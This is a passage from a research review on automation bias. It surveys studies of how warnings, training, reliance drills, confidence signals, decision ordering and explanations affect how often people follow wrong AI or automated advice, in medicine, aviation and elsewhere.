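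On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less bad advice and, if anything, slightly more good advice. The ratio of good to bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase. On the jar questions, people who saw the disclaimer relied less on both kinds of advice. The fall in almost complete adoption of bad advice was significant, but the ratio did not improve significantly by any measure. The disclaimer seems to have improved people's judgement on the logic questions but mostly made them more cautious about all advice on the jar questions.

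Even on the logic questions, where the disclaimer helped, the effect was modest. People with the disclaimer still followed 44% of the bad advice, and their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of people without it. Each participant saw only two questions of each type, and Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people learn to ignore it. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them think harder than someone who asks a chatbot first.

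#### A warning about a biased AI system

Vicente and Matute's three experiments used a task that people can do well without help. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue, and used this to decide whether the patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 images, but it made a systematic error. Vicente and Matute then had participants classify another 25 images alone to see whether the participants had picked up the system's bias.

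In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that the system was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising the errors did more to stop people following wrong suggestions and acquiring the bias, although the two figures are equivalent. However, Vicente and Matute cite research by Kim and Song in which, compared with giving no figure, both wordings reduced trust in and acceptance of an AI system's recommendations by similar amounts.

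The second experiment replaced the percentages with a general warning about possible errors and biases in AI, which also reduced how much of the bias people acquired. The third added a baseline group that received the warning but worked without the AI system. The warning again gave some protection, but warned people who used the biased AI system still made more errors on this task than people who worked without it.

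#### Instructions to be sceptical

Telling people to be sceptical demands more of them than a disclaimer does, but the evidence that it works is no better. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice, while others received only information. The experimenters measured performance with d′, a statistic for how well people distinguish two categories, such as real and fake images. Unlike the percentage of suggestions rejected, d′ does not improve if people simply become more inclined to give one answer.

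The instruction improved performance in one experiment, had no effect in another, and tended to make performance slightly worse in the other two. Neither the type of material nor the setting, laboratory or online, clearly explained the differences. This resembles Skitka's finding that telling students they must check every directive did not significantly reduce their errors. People may agree to check everything but be unable to keep doing it, or they may check without getting better at spotting errors.

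A warning can also change people's opinion of AI without changing what they believe in a particular case. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment in which participants read a misleading article written by an AI system. Some saw a disclaimer afterwards that AI can make mistakes, and others read a fuller explanation beforehand of why AI-generated content can mislead. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary of this research, such measures made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific misinformation. In this report's terms, they raised general awareness without producing enough case-specific awareness.

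#### When a warning is more likely to help

A warning may help when people can find the error by looking or thinking harder, which could explain the mixed results. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the screen, Vicente and Matute's participants could see which colour was more common, and the logic questions contained everything needed to answer them. By contrast, nobody can count the jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar, and Kıyak and colleagues designed their cases so that the evidence pointed both ways. People who become suspicious in these situations have little to check, so they can only change how much they trust the advice.

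This explanation is tentative because it does not account for the lack of a pattern in *Interacting with fallible AI*, and because the logic questions were very hard. People answered only 36% of them correctly before seeing any advice. Researchers also rarely measure the steps between a warning and a decision. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study recorded whether people relied on the AI, but few recorded whether they became suspicious or tried to verify its answer. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, 60% of the students who kept their diagnosis after seeing the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who kept theirs without seeing a warning. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the warning may have made some students think more carefully without changing their decisions.

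More specific information may work better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people received descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI system tends to fail. Across three types of task, this helped them detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. These descriptions are still a form of awareness, since they change neither the system nor the work around it, but they show people when to be suspicious. Writing them requires first finding out where the system fails.

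## What training and experience of failures add

People who are told exactly where a system fails still have to imagine the failure. Training can go further by having them practise checking the aid's output or work with an aid that makes errors. A warning mainly makes people more likely to suspect an output, whereas practice might also make them more likely to check it and interpret what they find correctly. Experiencing a failure might make the suspicion last longer, because people may remember an aid that misled them better than they remember an instruction.

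Training ranges from reading a page about ChatGPT to spending hours in a simulator. The simulator experiments are small, but they give the clearest evidence because they compare people who have seen the automated aid fail with people who have only been told that it can fail.

### Students who saw the aid miss faults

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, asked 24 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When part of the system failed, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. In an earlier four-hour session, they had practised finding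 and managing faults without the aid.

Every student heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it gave no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them after each part of the training how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with the first nine faults, then gave no alarm for the tenth and the thirteenth.

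| | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the fault at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the fault at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The difference at the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance, although the percentages appear to represent only 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. Bahner and colleagues counted an error only if the student had not responded before the system reached an extremely critical state, so the errors were not just slow reactions. The experimenter's feedback may explain part of the effect.

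At the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the trained students. A single failure during the test had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. The trained students had learned it from a failure that did no harm, an advantage that matters most in jobs where the first missed alarm could kill someone. But the second missed alarm came only three faults after the first, so the experiment cannot show whether either group would have stayed alert for months.

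The last fault tested commission errors. The aid sounded the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had made students look at the system more often while the aid was silent, but it had not made them check its diagnoses more thoroughly. On average, students opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

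Students who checked more thoroughly were less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Those who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. However, about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at all the evidence they needed to reject it.

### Why the benefit stays with the function that failed

Bahner and colleagues also summarise a companion experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Participants who experienced these false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that it might fail, but they did not look at the system more often while no alarm was showing. This second result is less certain because it comes from an exploratory analysis, but it mirrors the result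 for missed alarms.

One explanation is that people judge each function of an aid separately. A driver whose navigation app has sent them down a closed road may start to question its directions but still rely on it to warn of speed cameras. This is often reasonable, because a failure in one function may reveal little about another. Bahner and colleagues regard being able to make such distinctions as necessary for an appropriate level of trust. They also cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust spread between functions, so people may not judge functions separately in every system.

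Preventing the two kinds of error also requires different habits. Looking up particular readings after an alarm does not give people practice in watching the system when no alarm is showing.

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. This is feasible for an aid that only detects and diagnoses faults, but would be much harder for a general-purpose AI model, which one person might use in a morning to summarise a report, translate a letter and check a calculation. Someone who has found an invented reference in the model's output might still trust its arithmetic. Experience of a failure can have a large effect, but that effect may not extend beyond the function that failed, and general warnings, which cover every function, often have little effect.

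### How long the effect lasts

The same research group later tested whether one false diagnosis protects people against another. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students use a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. All were told that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Every student received a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones.

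Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not previously seen the aid fail accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (4.5%) who had seen it fail. Every student had received the warning, so the difference reflects the added effect of experience. The proportional reduction is larger than the one-third reduction from Skitka's bias training, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

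The early failure affected students' behaviour for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over the two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened an average of 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they did not take significantly longer to respond to the diagnoses. This is encouraging, because a long run of correct diagnoses could have led them to check less. But two hours in a laboratory is a much easier test than a year in a job where the aid is nearly always right.

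Practice at the underlying task may matter as much as seeing the aid fail. In the 2008 experiment, 74% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those in the 2010 experiment who had received a warning but had not seen a failure. One possible reason is that the 2010 students had to pass a test of finding faults without the aid to take part. They also checked much more thoroughly. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, including the version of the software, and neither was designed to test this explanation.

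Neither paper reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the results cannot rule out some over-rejection.

### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why 11 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them, but four of these five could not correctly recall what the readings showed when the experimenters questioned them immediately afterwards. Three of the four said the flow of nitrogen was normal, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

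Reichenbach and colleagues call the four students' mistake "looking-but-not-seeing". It resembles the airline pilots' phantom memories of signs that confirmed an engine fire. Forgetting alone does not explain it well, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall what they had checked. Eleven students are too few to estimate how common each kind of mistake is, but the results suggest that some apparent cases of strong automation bias are failures of attention rather than deliberate deference.

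If an instructor tells trainees to open four readings before accepting a diagnosis, they may learn to click on all four without thinking about them. A computer log would then show perfect verification. To detect this, the instructor could ask trainees what the readings showed and whether they fit the diagnosis.

### Courses in AI literacy

The Berlin students spent hours practising one task with one aid. Courses in AI literacy are usually broader, covering how AI models work, when they go wrong and how to use them. The simplest kind of instruction is close to a warning, and its results are similarly disappointing. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. All the students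 then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this over-reliance.

A practical workshop had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they discussed common problems in AI answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, evaluating the answer and revising the prompt. Two days after the workshop, the pupils used an AI model to help with six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

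The workshop changed how pupils used AI. Those who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop based on their timetables rather than at random, so the classes may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less motivated than the rest, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective. Clerc and colleagues also measured how pupils handled poor answers to incomplete prompts, but did not teach or test checking facts against outside sources. Still, the contrast with Puppart and Aru's text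 fits the idea that people need to practise checking, not just read about it.

Practice with an AI system does not guarantee that people will notice when it misleads them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both of these groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seemed to know that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led discussion, which could show students where the AI misled them.

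### A trial with trained doctors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had received much longer training. The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

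Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations appeared in only three. If they had no effect on the other three, they lowered scores on the cases with errors by about 28 points on average. The doctors did not have to use the recommendations, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to consult them.

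Twenty hours of training was therefore not enough, unless a loss of this size is acceptable. But the trial doesn't establish that the training was useless, because all the doctors had received it, and untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from a lack of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

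The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT misled doctors more than a colleague or textbook with the same errors would have done. This does not affect whether the training was sufficient, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whatever caused it.

Still, a course should aim for calibrated trust rather than mere suspicion. Calibrated trust means trusting a source as much as its accuracy justifies. The inserted errors affected half of the cases, which may be far more than the doctors had reason to expect, so relying on ChatGPT could have been a sensible policy that failed under unusual conditions. But the doctors had conventional resources too, and someone with well-calibrated trust would use those to check an important recommendation.

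A separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, illustrates the harm of too little trust. It enrolled 60 doctors in Pakistan who had also received AI training, and 58 completed the study. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors with access to it, so they would have scored higher on average by following it more closely. A course that made them doubt every output could have reduced their accuracy.

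Doctors with flawed advice in Qazi's trial also scored much higher than doctors without AI in this one. If the cases were equally difficult, an AI system with errors in half of its recommendations was still better on average than no AI. This comparison is speculative because the two trials may have used different cases and different groups of doctors. The second trial shows that trained doctors benefited from access to AI, but not that AI training improves diagnosis, since it again had no untrained group.

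Qazi's results make changes beyond training worth testing. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested such changes with 72 doctors trained in AI.

### West Point cadets and the public

Several years of education might do more than a short course. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Cadets learn about military decision-making and the responsible use of AI. In the experiment, participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

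On the easier images, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials where the advice was right. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Rejecting correct advice was much more common than following wrong advice, and about equally common in both groups, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias therefore did not seem to come from rejecting correct advice more often. However, the study counts anyone who did not change their answer after correct advice as having rejected it. The 236 cadets each saw five easier images, with AI advice in 44% of trials, so they would have had about 519 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it appears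 to cover nearly all of them, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, many of these "rejections" were people keeping an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

The cadets also paid more attention to descriptions of a source's reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the source had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. This would usually be a good habit, but it could not improve accuracy in the experiment because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was correct, regardless of how they described the source.

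The study cannot isolate the effect of training. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice round, compared with 52% for the public, and people who are good at a task need advice less. Cadets were also more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering. The researchers surveyed the cadets in 2025, three years after the public, and only 45% of those they contacted completed the survey. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets had all been admitted to one demanding American institution.

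The cadets' advantage remained after controlling for practice accuracy, sex, age, trust in AI and AI background. These controls could not account for unmeasured differences, such as how seriously people took the task. Because AI background was almost unrelated to automation bias, any benefit of the cadets' education may have come from practice in making decisions rather than from lessons about AI. The researchers think training probably contributed but acknowledge they cannot prove it. An academy could test this by randomly assigning some cadets to take a course on AI-assisted decisions a term earlier than others, then comparing the two groups when only the first has taken it.

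### Seeding errors into everyday work

If experiencing a failure helps but the effect may fade, an employer could repeat the experience. Airports already do something similar with baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* describes software that inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one. The inserted images make threats seem less rare and let the software give screeners frequent feedback on their performance.

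Inserted targets may also directly improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that such targets helped in laboratory searches for rare objects. It also notes that US airport screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. This is only indirect evidence about automation bias, because the screeners are looking for threats themselves, not deciding whether to accept a recommendation. But the problem is similar, because people in both jobs may see hundreds of harmless cases before one that requires them to act.

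Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose applying the idea to AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether the user notices. Hunter and colleagues compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. The paper's main example is an AI system that drafts doctors' replies to patients. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the system would deliberately include a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send the email, the software would block it and point out the mistake.

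Drills avoid some of the weaknesses of warnings. People experience failure in their own job and get feedback on an error they have just made. The organisation can also see whether they catch errors, rather than relying on their own reports of how carefully they check. It could respond to a first failed drill with a simple reminder and offer a course to people who keep failing. If many people fail, Hunter and colleagues suggest redesigning the work or even removing the AI system.

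At the suggested rate, however, drills would provide little information about any one person. A doctor who sends 40 emails a day would face a drill about once every 25 working days, or roughly ten times a year. If the doctor missed three of the ten errors, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results would be more useful across a hospital with 100 such doctors, which would run about 1,000 drills a year. More frequent drills would measure individuals better, but they would take more time and could make the AI system seem less reliable than it is.

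Drills that use deliberate errors could lead people to reject sound AI advice, a risk Hunter and colleagues recognise. They recommend explaining after each drill that people should neither dismiss AI advice nor follow it blindly. They also warn that drills could make employees anxious or lead them to use other AI systems that their employer does not monitor. In an emergency, a deliberate error could be dangerous even if the organisation planned to correct it quickly. Doctors might therefore need a way to suspend drills, and some organisations should run them only in a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues give nuclear command as one example.

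The Berlin experiments also suggest that inserting wrong recommendations might teach people to check recommendations but not to look for problems the system has not flagged. An employer concerned about omission errors would also need to remove some correct alerts, which is riskier because the screen would then not show a real problem.

Hunter and colleagues report no results for reliance drills, but propose a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students. One group would answer questions without AI, another with AI assistance, and a third with the same assistance plus one or two deliberate errors followed by feedback. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the drills improved overall performance or merely made students more suspicious. The closest existing evidence is Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, in which a single early failure made students less likely to accept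 a later one. That failure occurred at most about two hours before the final test, whereas a doctor might go weeks between drills.

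## How system design affects reliance on wrong output

Training has to stay effective until the aid next fails, which may be months later. A design change can take effect every time an output appears, even if the user has forgotten the training. The system can flag doubtful outputs, withhold its advice until the user has made a judgement, or make the advice easier to check and correct.

### Confidence signals

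A confidence signal shows how likely a particular output is to be right, so it can help users suspect an error. A pharmacist who knows only a system's overall error rate would have a reason to doubt a specific output if it had a low confidence rating.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested the effect of showing pilots an automated aid's confidence as it changed. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working,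 so the updates may have helped them recover from errors as well as avoid them. The other pilots did worse even though they had a general awareness of the aid's reliability.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a recent follow-up to Qazi's earlier trial, applied the idea to AI models. In it, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating of each recommendation as a number and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

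Both groups had AI training, so the trial suggests that better design can add to the benefits of training. If the cues made a difference only in the three flawed cases, they raised scores in those cases by about 15 points. By the same reasoning, flawed recommendations in the earlier trial lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points per affected case, so the cues may have recovered roughly half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group with error-free recommendations.

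The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. ChatGPT's test accuracy is the same for every case, so it can give users only general awareness. McGuirl and Sarter's results suggest that the traffic light is more likely to have made the difference, but confirming this would have required a group that saw only the accuracy figure.

#### When the signal is wrong

According to the trial's registration, three AI models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The traffic light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also generated the recommendations. In the trial, GPT-5.1 rated errors that the researchers had inserted. It might be worse at recognising its own errors, and the other two models might miss some of the same ones. The traffic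 light could therefore be less reliable in a hospital than in the trial.

A green light beside a wrong recommendation could do more harm than no light, because it gives the doctor a reason not to check. The strict rule for green should make this rare, but it probably also puts an orange light beside much sound advice. If almost every recommendation is orange, the doctor learns almost nothing from the colour.

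In the invented example of an aid with 50 wrong outputs in every 1,000, suppose a signal flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, which makes 40 wrong and 95 correct outputs. A user who checks everything flagged, and judges 80% of the checks correctly, catches 32 errors with 135 checks. A user who checks all 1,000 outputs with the same accuracy catches 40. The signal saves 865 checks, but it leaves 10 wrong outputs unflagged, and a user who has come to rely on the flags will probably miss them all. The signal is itself a decision aid, so people can make omission errors by relying on it.

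People may also make little use of the confidence level a system shows them. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI system gave each person 10 correct predictions and 2 wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction and the system's confidence became 14.6 percentage points less accurate when the prediction was wrong. The confidence level may have prevented a larger drop, but the study could not test this because no group saw predictions without it.

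### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, means arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied it to AI advice. They found that measures such as making people decide before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance compared with only adding explanations.

Someone who reaches an answer before seeing the aid's output will notice if the two disagree, and so has a reason to doubt the output. Deciding first might also reduce omission errors, which warnings and prompts have largely failed to do. A radiologist who has searched the whole image before seeing any computer marks has less opportunity to treat the absence of a mark as reassurance. But the method takes time, and it doesn't suit alarms, which are meant to draw attention to something the person hasn't noticed.

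Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see an AI's suggestion, using their lay participants and 153 primary care doctors, who had to name skin diseases from photographs. Some people judged each image before seeing the suggestion. Others saw it from the start, then reconsidered the image with the suggestion hidden so that both groups had two attempts. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, but Xu and colleagues report that seeing the suggestion first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong.

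Participants were also classed as "deferential" if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. The proportion of deferential lay people rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points when they saw the AI's suggestion first, although this increase was not statistically significant after controls. The largest increase among doctors, 19 points, was in the group that received written explanations from an AI model. The measure is crude because each participant saw only two or three images that the AI had misjudged. A doctor who found those images difficult could count as deferential without having been influenced by the AI.

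#### When seeing the advice first works better

Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* found some advantages in the opposite order, with the AI's analysis shown first. In the trial, 70 US doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who worked alone first averaged 75%, rising to 82% after they consulted the AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

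These results are compatible with the skin disease study. Everett and colleagues did not insert any errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. Seeing its analysis first therefore usually meant getting good advice sooner, so the trial provides little evidence about protection from automation bias. Deciding first makes people less willing to change their minds, which protects them from bad advice but can also make them resist good advice. Which order is better depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

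The trial also revealed an unexpected problem with asking the AI second. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its suggestions often moved towards what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A doctor might take this agreement as independent confirmation when the AI had partly copied the answer. A designer could avoid the problem by hiding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has completed its own analysis.

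On difficult tasks, it is not enough for people to decide before they see the AI's advice. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study all answered the logic questions first, yet they often switched to bad advice. Most of their first answers were wrong, so disagreement with the AI gave them little indication of which answer to trust.

### Explanations

An explanation could help users check an output and judge what the check shows. If an AI system reports a tumour and points to a shadow in the upper left of a scan, the radiologist knows where to look. But an explanation can also persuade users whether or not the conclusion is correct.

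Xu and colleagues tested four displays on their lay participants. One showed only a prediction and a confidence level. The other three each added one feature, which was a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from an AI model. The table shows how people's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
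|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the largest average improvement in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the plain display, because the AI was right about 10 of the 12 images. On these figures, adding a written explanation would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. An explanation that increases automation bias can therefore still improve accuracy when the system is highly accurate, but whether this is acceptable depends on the kind of errors that result, since a missed melanoma is far more harmful than a needless appointment.

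The wrong explanations were rarely obviously wrong. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, citing a mismatch between its two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person who checked the photograph would have seen some. That would have seemed to confirm the diagnosis, even though the explanation had determined what the person looked for.

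The primary care doctors lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, attributes this to experience. Doctors can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more.

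However, the doctors may have been less resilient than they appeared. Without AI, they put the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway could adopt the AI's wrong answer without changing the score. It is also unclear whether doctors do better without explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they performed best with the prediction alone, but the advantage over written explanations was not statistically significant.

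#### Explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

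Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning from an AI were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses do not support this very well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those in the plain format.

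Part of the improvement came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. The reasoning also made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, even when the explanation contained an error. They followed 94.0% of such diagnoses, compared with 81.2% in the plain format. This improved accuracy but suggests that they were not examining every step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers controlled for whether the AI's output was correct, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this left fewer cases to compare.

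Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, following its top suggestion 80.0% of the time when both the suggestion and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so people stop looking for other possibilities. The comparison between formats is rough because the AI made its errors on different cases in each one. With 20 cases in total, a few difficult ones could have greatly affected the results.

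#### The cost of checking

These results plausibly differ because only some explanations make errors easier to find. For example, an AI model might summarise a 60-page contract and include the claim that the tenant may leave after six months. If it also quotes the relevant clause and gives the page number, the reader can check the claim in a minute instead of an hour. If it instead adds two paragraphs about why such clauses are common, the answer sounds better but is no easier to check.

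The effort needed to check an explanation depends on the reader's knowledge as well as on the explanation. A dermatologist can quickly see that a mole's slight asymmetry is unimportant, but a lay person would have to learn dermatology first, so they would find it much easier to accept the explanation than to test it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias.

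This account may also explain why step-by-step reasoning did little to expose GPT-4's errors. A radiologist had to interpret the scan to check the reasoning, and that was most of the original task. None of these experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check while keeping it equally persuasive, so the account remains a hypothesis.

### Displays that inform and displays that command

Designers can also limit how much of the decision an aid makes. A status display only reports a condition, such as ice on the wings, while a command display also recommends a response. Pilots using a status display have to work out the response themselves, which gives them another chance to notice if the display is wrong.

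In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays with 27 pilots who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no display, especially if they had a command display. The pilots had followed the displays even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

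A later experiment did not show the same pattern. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested 56 engineering students on the spacecraft simulation from the Berlin training experiments. One group of 14 had no aid. The second group's aid diagnosed faults, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the student approved. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

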